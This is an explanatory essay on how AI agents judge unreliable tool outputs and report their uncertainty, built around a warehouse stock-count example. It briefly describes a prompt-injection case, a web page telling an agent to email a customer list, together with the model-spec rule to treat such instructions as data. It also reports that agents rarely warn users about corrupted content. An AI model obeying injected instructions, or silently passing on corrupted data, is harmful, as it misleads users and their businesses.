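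When the test questions were close to the training questions, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy than with consistency. In arithmetic, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. In medicine, where the test topics differed more from the training topics, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic also correlated more strongly with consistency when tested on science or medicine.

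So the models learned how well they did on familiar kinds of question, and on unfamiliar kinds they mostly predicted success whenever they strongly favoured one answer. This works when a model's answers vary, but it misses errors that the model makes every time, which a convincing false document can cause. Yax and colleagues did not test documents, but in experiments by Zhou, Medina and Chawla, misleading passages made models answer wrongly while their measured uncertainty stayed low.

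The training also left the models unable to answer questions, so an operator would have to run a trained copy alongside the original. The study covered only small models that answered without written reasoning.

### Teaching a model when the context applies

Yax and colleagues' models judged questions, but not the accompanying material. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues trained models to judge whether a rule in the context window should decide the answer. They call this the rule's jurisdiction.

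They first wrote a test of 3,500 questions based on false theories. In one, a user gives three worked examples of a home-made law of mechanics, in which force equals mass times final velocity divided by time. The user then asks for the actual average force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The home-made law gives 24 newtons, but the correct answer is 8, because force depends on the change in velocity.

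Among answers that matched either the true rule or the false one, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the true rule 55% of the time, Kimi K3 45% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%. Some of these failures may be misunderstandings, since a user who supplies a rule and three worked examples might seem to want a fourth. In tests on the Qwen3 base models, removing the examples raised the share of true answers by 30 percentage points on average, compared with 7.5 for removing the statement of the false rule.

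Li and colleagues then trained four small models on two kinds of exercise. In one, the examples follow a rule that applies to the question. In the other, they follow a private or unused rule that does not apply, and the model has to answer without it. The prompt's wording shows which exercise it is, and the training corrects only the final answer. The next table shows how often the models followed the true rule in the test of false theories, and their scores on ICLEval, a separate test of learning from valid examples.

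| Model | True rule followed | ICLEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 27.7% → 27.4% | 67.2% → 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.5% → 34.0% | 69.7% → 76.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.1% → 36.9% | 72.3% → 78.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% → 43.3% | 64.3% → 69.3% |

Three of the four models resisted false rules more often, and all four became better at using valid ones. Models that had only become more suspicious of every rule would not have improved at both, so this is good evidence of a gain in sensitivity. But every model still followed false rules more often than valid ones.

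When the researchers left out the exercises with rules that did not apply, the trained Qwen3-8B followed the true rule only 17% of the time, worse than before training. They also checked whether the model had merely learned to reject anything described as "private". They wrote two versions of each question, calling the rule private in one and official in the other, and stated in both that it applied. The trained model gave the same answer to both versions in 97% of the pairs, so its answers did not depend on the label alone.

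### How this compares with training for patients

Patients in metacognitive training practise on neutral material, such as half-finished drawings, in the hope that better judgment will carry over to their delusions. Researchers have tested a similar transfer in models, with mixed results. Xuan and colleagues' calibration training carried over to a new search tool, but the ability to predict accuracy did not extend far beyond questions like those used in training. This work did not test whether practice on ordinary questions helps a model deal with corrupted inputs, so that remains only a suggestion. Li and colleagues' exercises contained misleading rules like those in the test, so they were not neutral in this sense.

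Patients and models get more similar feedback on their confidence. A patient who was sure that a drawing showed a lemon sees it turn into a frog, and a model that was sure of a wrong answer loses points in training. But the patient can apply the lesson the same evening, whereas the reward changes the model's parameters over many examples. Telling a model about its mistakes during a conversation may be much less effective. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which language models, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence after seeing how they had performed.

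In patients, the training raised cognitive insight mainly in those who started with little of it. The model studies show a similar pattern, although neither set out to test it. In Li and colleagues' results, models that scored lower on false theories before training gained more. In Xuan and colleagues' results, the worst-calibrated model improved most in absolute terms, but error fell by a similar proportion in all three models, which suggests that the worst one improved more because it started with more error. With only four models in one study and three in the other, differences in size and design could also explain the pattern. A better test would give identical training to copies of one model that started with different levels of overconfidence. It should also include copies that started out too suspicious, since training that only added doubt would probably make them worse.

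## How to report an uncertain observation

An agent that weighs a doubtful input correctly still has to tell someone about it. In the warehouse, the clerk who makes the promise to the customer knows only what the agent writes.

A good report of a doubtful observation keeps five things apart:

- the content of the input, such as a count of 46 pumps
- its source
- the reason for doubting it
- the speaker's own belief after discounting it
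- what would settle the matter

The listener can then replace one of these parts without losing the rest. If a technician finds that the software fault never touched the pump records, the clerk can drop the reason for doubt and go back to the count. A clerk who has heard only a conclusion can't do this, because they don't know what it was based on.

### Three replies to the clerk

Here are three ways the agent could answer the question about shipping forty pumps today.

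| Version | The agent's reply |
|---|---|
| Silent adoption | "Yes, we have 46 in stock." |
| Silent correction | "We can probably ship forty today." |
| Full disclosure | "Probably. The stock database lists 46, but about one count in five has been wrong since last month's update, and we have no other record. I'd put the chance that we have forty at about 80%. Someone can count the shelf tomorrow." |

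With the first reply, the clerk can promise the pumps at once, and usually nothing will go wrong. But the clerk doesn't know there is a risk, so they have no reason to offer a later date or to keep the lorry waiting until someone has checked. If the pumps are missing, they also won't know whether the cause was the agent, the database or a thief.

Silent correction conveys roughly the right degree of belief, but the clerk can easily misuse it. Suppose they take "probably" to mean 80%, then open the database themselves and see 46. If they treat this as a second, independent and equally strong piece of evidence, they will be about 94% sure, although they have learned nothing new. A clerk who already knows about the fault may instead discount the agent's answer again and end up at 64% (80% of 80%). Both mistakes are understandable, because the agent didn't tell the clerk that it had used the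 database or allowed for the fault.

Full disclosure prevents both mistakes and leaves the decision with the clerk, who knows the customer. If the order earns $100 and there is an 80% chance that the pumps are in stock, promising the order makes money on average as long as a broken promise costs less than $400. The agent may not know what a broken promise costs, but the clerk might, and can also ask the customer whether tomorrow would do. The clerk still has to trust the agent's 80% estimate.

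### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence services have long dealt with this problem, because the person who collects a report is often not the person who uses it. During the Second World War, the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed a two-part grade, with a letter for the source and a number for the information. NATO still uses it.

| Source | Information |
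|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: completely credible |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability unknown | 6: truth unknown |

The letter depends mainly on the source's record, and the number depends mainly on how well the report fits other information, especially from independent sources. An improbable report from an excellent source gets A5, and a well-confirmed report from a known liar gets E1. The count of 46 might get C6, because the database is fairly reliable and the company has nothing to compare the count with.

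Graders are instructed to choose the letter and the number independently, but they mostly don't. Research from the 1960s found that graders usually gave matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3. Later work suggested that they use the source's reliability as a clue to the information's credibility, but not the other way round.

Accurate grading would produce some matching between the two grades, since good sources give true reports more often. But if the grader chose "2" mainly because the source was a B, a reader who sees B2 will count the source's good record twice.

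Readers can interpret the grades on reports inconsistently. In 1975, US Army researchers gave captains reports with different grades and asked which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. The captains also assigned a probability to each grade. In about a third of cases, their choices conflicted with these probabilities or did not clearly agree with them, and most captains were inconsistent at least once.

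A more recent experiment asked 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts to rate information using only its grades for source reliability and information credibility. Both grades affected every rating. Analysts rated E1 slightly above A5 for likely accuracy but A5 above E1 for trustworthiness, even though both questions were about the information, not the source. A good credibility grade also raised the ratings more when the source was reliable. The wording of the question therefore changed how much weight analysts gave each grade.

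The earlier finding that people judge less consistently when the two grades conflict may have come from the scoring method, because it did not appear when the experimenters scored consistency differently. In the group of 74, judgments were least consistent when the grades matched.

An agent could attach grades like these to its tool results, but a plain sentence is probably better for the clerk. "One count in five has been wrong" is more precise than "C", and the clerk can understand it without a table.

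### Likelihood and confidence

The agent's figure of 80% could come from thousands of counts the company has checked since the update, or from a manager's guess of "one in five" after a bad week. Intelligence analysts call the 80% a likelihood, and use "confidence" to describe how good the basis for it is.

If nobody has measured how accurate the database is, checking a single shelf can change the agent's estimate a lot, but after thousands of checks, one more would hardly change it. So when the agent reports low confidence, the clerk knows that a little checking could help a lot.

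The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets rules for reporting both likelihood and confidence in its *Analytic Standards* (2015). The standards give analysts seven terms for likelihood, each with a range. For example, "likely" means 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. An analyst who also gives a confidence level "must not combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood" in one sentence. Otherwise a reader can easily take "high confidence" to mean that the event is highly likely. The agent's 80% falls on the boundary between "likely" and "very likely", so the number is clearer here than either term.

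The same directive covers most of the other parts of a good report. Analysts have to describe the quality of their sources, including how old the information is and whether someone might be trying to deceive them. They must distinguish the information from their assumptions and judgments, and explain what follows if an assumption is wrong. Where appropriate, they also name the signs that would change their minds, such as tomorrow's count in the clerk's case.

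Some critics object to separating likelihood from confidence. If an analyst puts an event at 99%, the true chance can't be much higher, and "low confidence" in such an extreme figure makes little sense. Both analysts and ordinary people treat likelihood and confidence as related. Policymakers have also had trouble understanding confidence levels, particularly when an assessment put one in the same sentence as a likelihood. An agent can avoid the term "confidence" by describing the basis for its estimate, for instance "based on 500 checks last month" or "this is a rough guess".

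### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) classes tool results, documents, search results and reports from sub-agents, even those that are copies of Claude, as "conversational inputs", which Claude should evaluate with good judgment. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is "clear evidence it is faulty", but should show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". Anthropic also asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when relevant, and not to convey more or less confidence than it has.

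Under this guidance, the warehouse agent should not simply trust the database, because the agent's instructions describe the fault. The faulty-tool example doesn't settle how far to discount a source that is still right four times in five, or how much to tell the clerk. The general request to express the right amount of confidence would rule out silent adoption, but silent correction might satisfy it.

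OpenAI issued the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the document is now organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that this guidance also covers context from tools, and that models should make errors and risks visible.

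The subsection on context mainly concerns the user's intentions, not whether a stock count is true. A rule that both companies have used against prompt injection doesn't address that question either. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* records that in the first Model Spec, from 2024, OpenAI had its models assume that tool outputs and quoted text "contain untrusted data" and treat any instructions in them as information. Anthropic has an almost identical rule for Claude. The rule protects an agent from a web page that tells it to email the customer list to a stranger, but it doesn't help if a stock count of 46 is wrong, because the count isn't an instruction.

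In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the October text similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. One such case is a source that is usually right.

KIberblick reports OpenAI's acknowledgment that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude on the web page for Claude's constitution.

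### Whether models say how sure they are

An agent's report of its own belief is useful only if the agent holds that belief. Researchers say a model is faithfully calibrated when the confidence it expresses matches its internal confidence. They estimate internal confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, or from how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. If a model names the same supplier in 60 of 100 attempts, "almost certainly" would overstate its confidence and "probably" would be about right.

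Faithful calibration differs from ordinary calibration, which compares confidence with accuracy. A model that always gives the same wrong answer and expresses complete confidence in it is perfectly faithful. Users need both, but only faithfulness concerns disclosure.

In their July 2026 review, Liu and colleagues report that leading models, both open and commercial, largely fail at it, even with specially written prompts and existing methods for improving calibration. A standing instruction telling the model that it has good metacognition helped consistently, as did a training reward for confidence that separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Both also made the models' expressions of uncertainty more helpful. Some of these experiments are the reviewers' own, so independent replication would be valuable.

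Confidence can also drift during a conversation. The review describes debates between models in which each became more certain as the argument went on. Sometimes both sides claimed a high chance of winning, though they could not both be right. The models' private reasoning did not always match their stated confidence.

According to a study by Cash and Oppenheimer that the review covers, GPT-5, unlike the earlier GPT-4o, could describe how much weight it had given to different factors in a decision about as well as people can. An agent with this ability could tell the clerk how far the database had moved its estimate. It might still leave something out, since models can fail to identify which words in their context affect their answers.

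How a model words its confidence affects how well people judge its answers. In a 2025 study, *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues had people read a model's explanations and estimate how likely its answers were to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

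The improvement depended on wording that varied with the model's confidence, so a standard disclaimer on every reply would not have the same effect.

### How warnings get lost

An agent's report may have readers besides the clerk. An agent on a long job summarises its history, saves notes for later sessions and hands work to other agents. Each time, a model rewrites the record, and "46 according to the database, which is often wrong" can become "46 in stock". The warning can get dropped because it is long and looks like background, while the next task needs the number.

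If each rewriting has a 90% chance of keeping the warning attached to a number, the warning has a 59% chance of surviving five rewritings, while the number will almost certainly survive. Once the warning is lost, later rewritings won't restore it, because an agent that receives only the number has no reason to add one.

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared models' summaries of scientific papers with the original texts. The models often turned findings about the people in a particular study into general claims. Some models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, even when instructed to be accurate. In a direct comparison, the odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for models as for human writers. A limit on a finding differs from a warning about a source, but both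 are qualifications that make a sentence longer and less striking.

In a closer case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a summary that reduced its own warning about fan fiction to the word "may". Nobody appears to have measured how many times a note can typically be rewritten before its warning about a source is lost. Researchers could easily test this by passing flagged notes through a chain of agents and counting the flags that remain at each step.

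Google described a related problem in its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5. An outside developer had connected the model to the game *Pokémon Red/Blue*, along with software that kept summaries and goals. In the original game, the player gets past a thirsty guard by giving him a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, the guard wants tea. Gemini mixed up the two versions and spent many hours looking for the tea, which doesn't exist in the original.

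The report calls the worst cases "context poisoning". In these, false information about the game had got into the goals and summaries in many places, so the model kept reading its own mistake back as fact and could take a very long time to recover. In a second run, the developer told Gemini to play as if it had never seen the game. This seems to have prevented several such mistakes, but it may also have stopped the model from using correct knowledge that would have helped, as too much distrust usually does.

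This is an early example of a false belief persisting in an agent's notes, but not of a lost warning, because nobody had flagged the tea. The evidence is also limited to a few long runs, observed without a control. Still, the example shows how much a source label could matter. A note that read "The guard wants tea (from memory, not seen in this game)" would have given the model something to check.

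Research on the sleeper effect suggests that people also lose track of warnings. But a person who has forgotten why they doubted a story may still remember doubting it. An agent that starts work from a summary won't know about any doubt the summary leaves out.

### Records that the model cannot rewrite

One remedy is to keep the source of each claim outside the text that the model writes. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS that does this with signed receipts. It works as follows:

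1. The model requests a tool call, and ordinary software carries it out.
2. The software writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, digital fingerprints of the request and the result, and key facts such as the number of items found.
3. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model doesn't have, so the model cannot forge one.
4. The model writes its answer and labels each claim with its basis and the receipt that supports it.
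5. The software compares the claims with the receipts and shows the user how well each part of the answer is supported.

The labels come from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which began classifying knowledge by its source almost two thousand years ago. Each label marks a statement as a tool result, the model's inference, an outside source's claim, a conclusion the model drew because a search found nothing, a comparison, or a claim with no evidence. "Alice sent three emails" can come straight from a tool, but "Alice is worried about the deadline" is an inference, and the user sees it labeled as one.

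Basu tested the system on 1,800 invented answers in four languages, two thirds of which contained a planted error. It caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. The check took less than 15 milliseconds per answer. The rate at which models supplied the labels ranged from about 85% for open models to 92% for Claude, and the system treats an unlabelled answer as unsupported.

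These receipts would not have caught the fault in the warehouse. The database did return 46, so the reply "Yes, we have 46 in stock" would match its receipt and could earn the top rating, "Fully Verified". Basu reports that answers with this rating were correct 98.7% of the time, but the test assumed the tools' outputs were correct. A clerk who saw "Fully Verified" beside the count would probably trust it more, so on its own the system could make silent adoption worse.

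Receipts could still help if they had an added field for the source's known reliability. The software could copy "about one count in five wrong since the update" into every receipt from the stock database and display it beside any claim that cites one. The warning would then survive summaries and hand-offs as long as the reference to the receipt did. If someone discovered a fault later, the company could also search for every claim that depended on the bad result. And an agent that found the same receipt cited in a spreadsheet and an email could count them as a single source.

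When NabaOS doesn't control the tools, as when a separate agent browses the web, it checks the finished work by fetching the cited pages again, repeating calculations and consulting other sources. Fetching pages again exposed 78.4% of invented web addresses. These checks take longer, between 200 and 500 milliseconds, but consulting another source can reveal that a tool was wrong, which a receipt can't.

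### Too many caveats

Routine disclosure buries people in warnings. A clerk who handles sixty orders a day doesn't want a paragraph about the database with each one, and will soon stop reading it. At a fault rate like the 0.8% that one detector found in public tools, if an agent warned about every tool result, only about one warning in 125 would point to a real fault.

The stock database is different because the agent knows that one count in five is wrong. A workable rule is to mention a fault when it could change what the user does. The agent should warn a clerk who is about to promise 40 pumps from a listed 46, but not one who asks how much a pump weighs. The warning can be as short as "Probably, but the stock count is unreliable until someone checks the shelf", and the agent can give the details if the clerk asks.

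Under ODNI's directive, analysts should put the main message first and avoid boilerplate when they explain what has changed. They can also describe the strengths and weaknesses of all their sources in a single summary statement. The agent could likewise tell the clerk once each morning that all stock counts are doubtful, and then mark only the orders where that matters. The directive also forbids analysts to "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". An agent that lists every possible problem without making an estimate gives the clerk too many caveats and no judgment.

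Current agents mostly err by warning users too rarely. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested warned the user in 4.2% of the answers that repeated corrupted content. It is still unclear how much an instruction to disclose conflicts raises that figure.

The agent should include the warning even on days when the count turns out to be right, because it can't tell those days apart when it answers. It has the same evidence on the four days when the count is right as on the fifth, when it is wrong. Others argue that the clerk loses nothing by hearing a plain "yes" if the forty pumps are there, but four good results in a row may lead the clerk to believe that the database is fine.

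The argument is stronger when the agent has independent grounds for its answer. Suppose a search tool returns the wrong animal as the first to orbit the Earth, and the agent correctly answers "Laika" from memory. A user who wanted a quiz answer doesn't need an account of the search, but the operator does, because the same tool will return other wrong results to agents that can't check them from memory. The agent should give the user the answer and report the fault to whoever can repair the tool.
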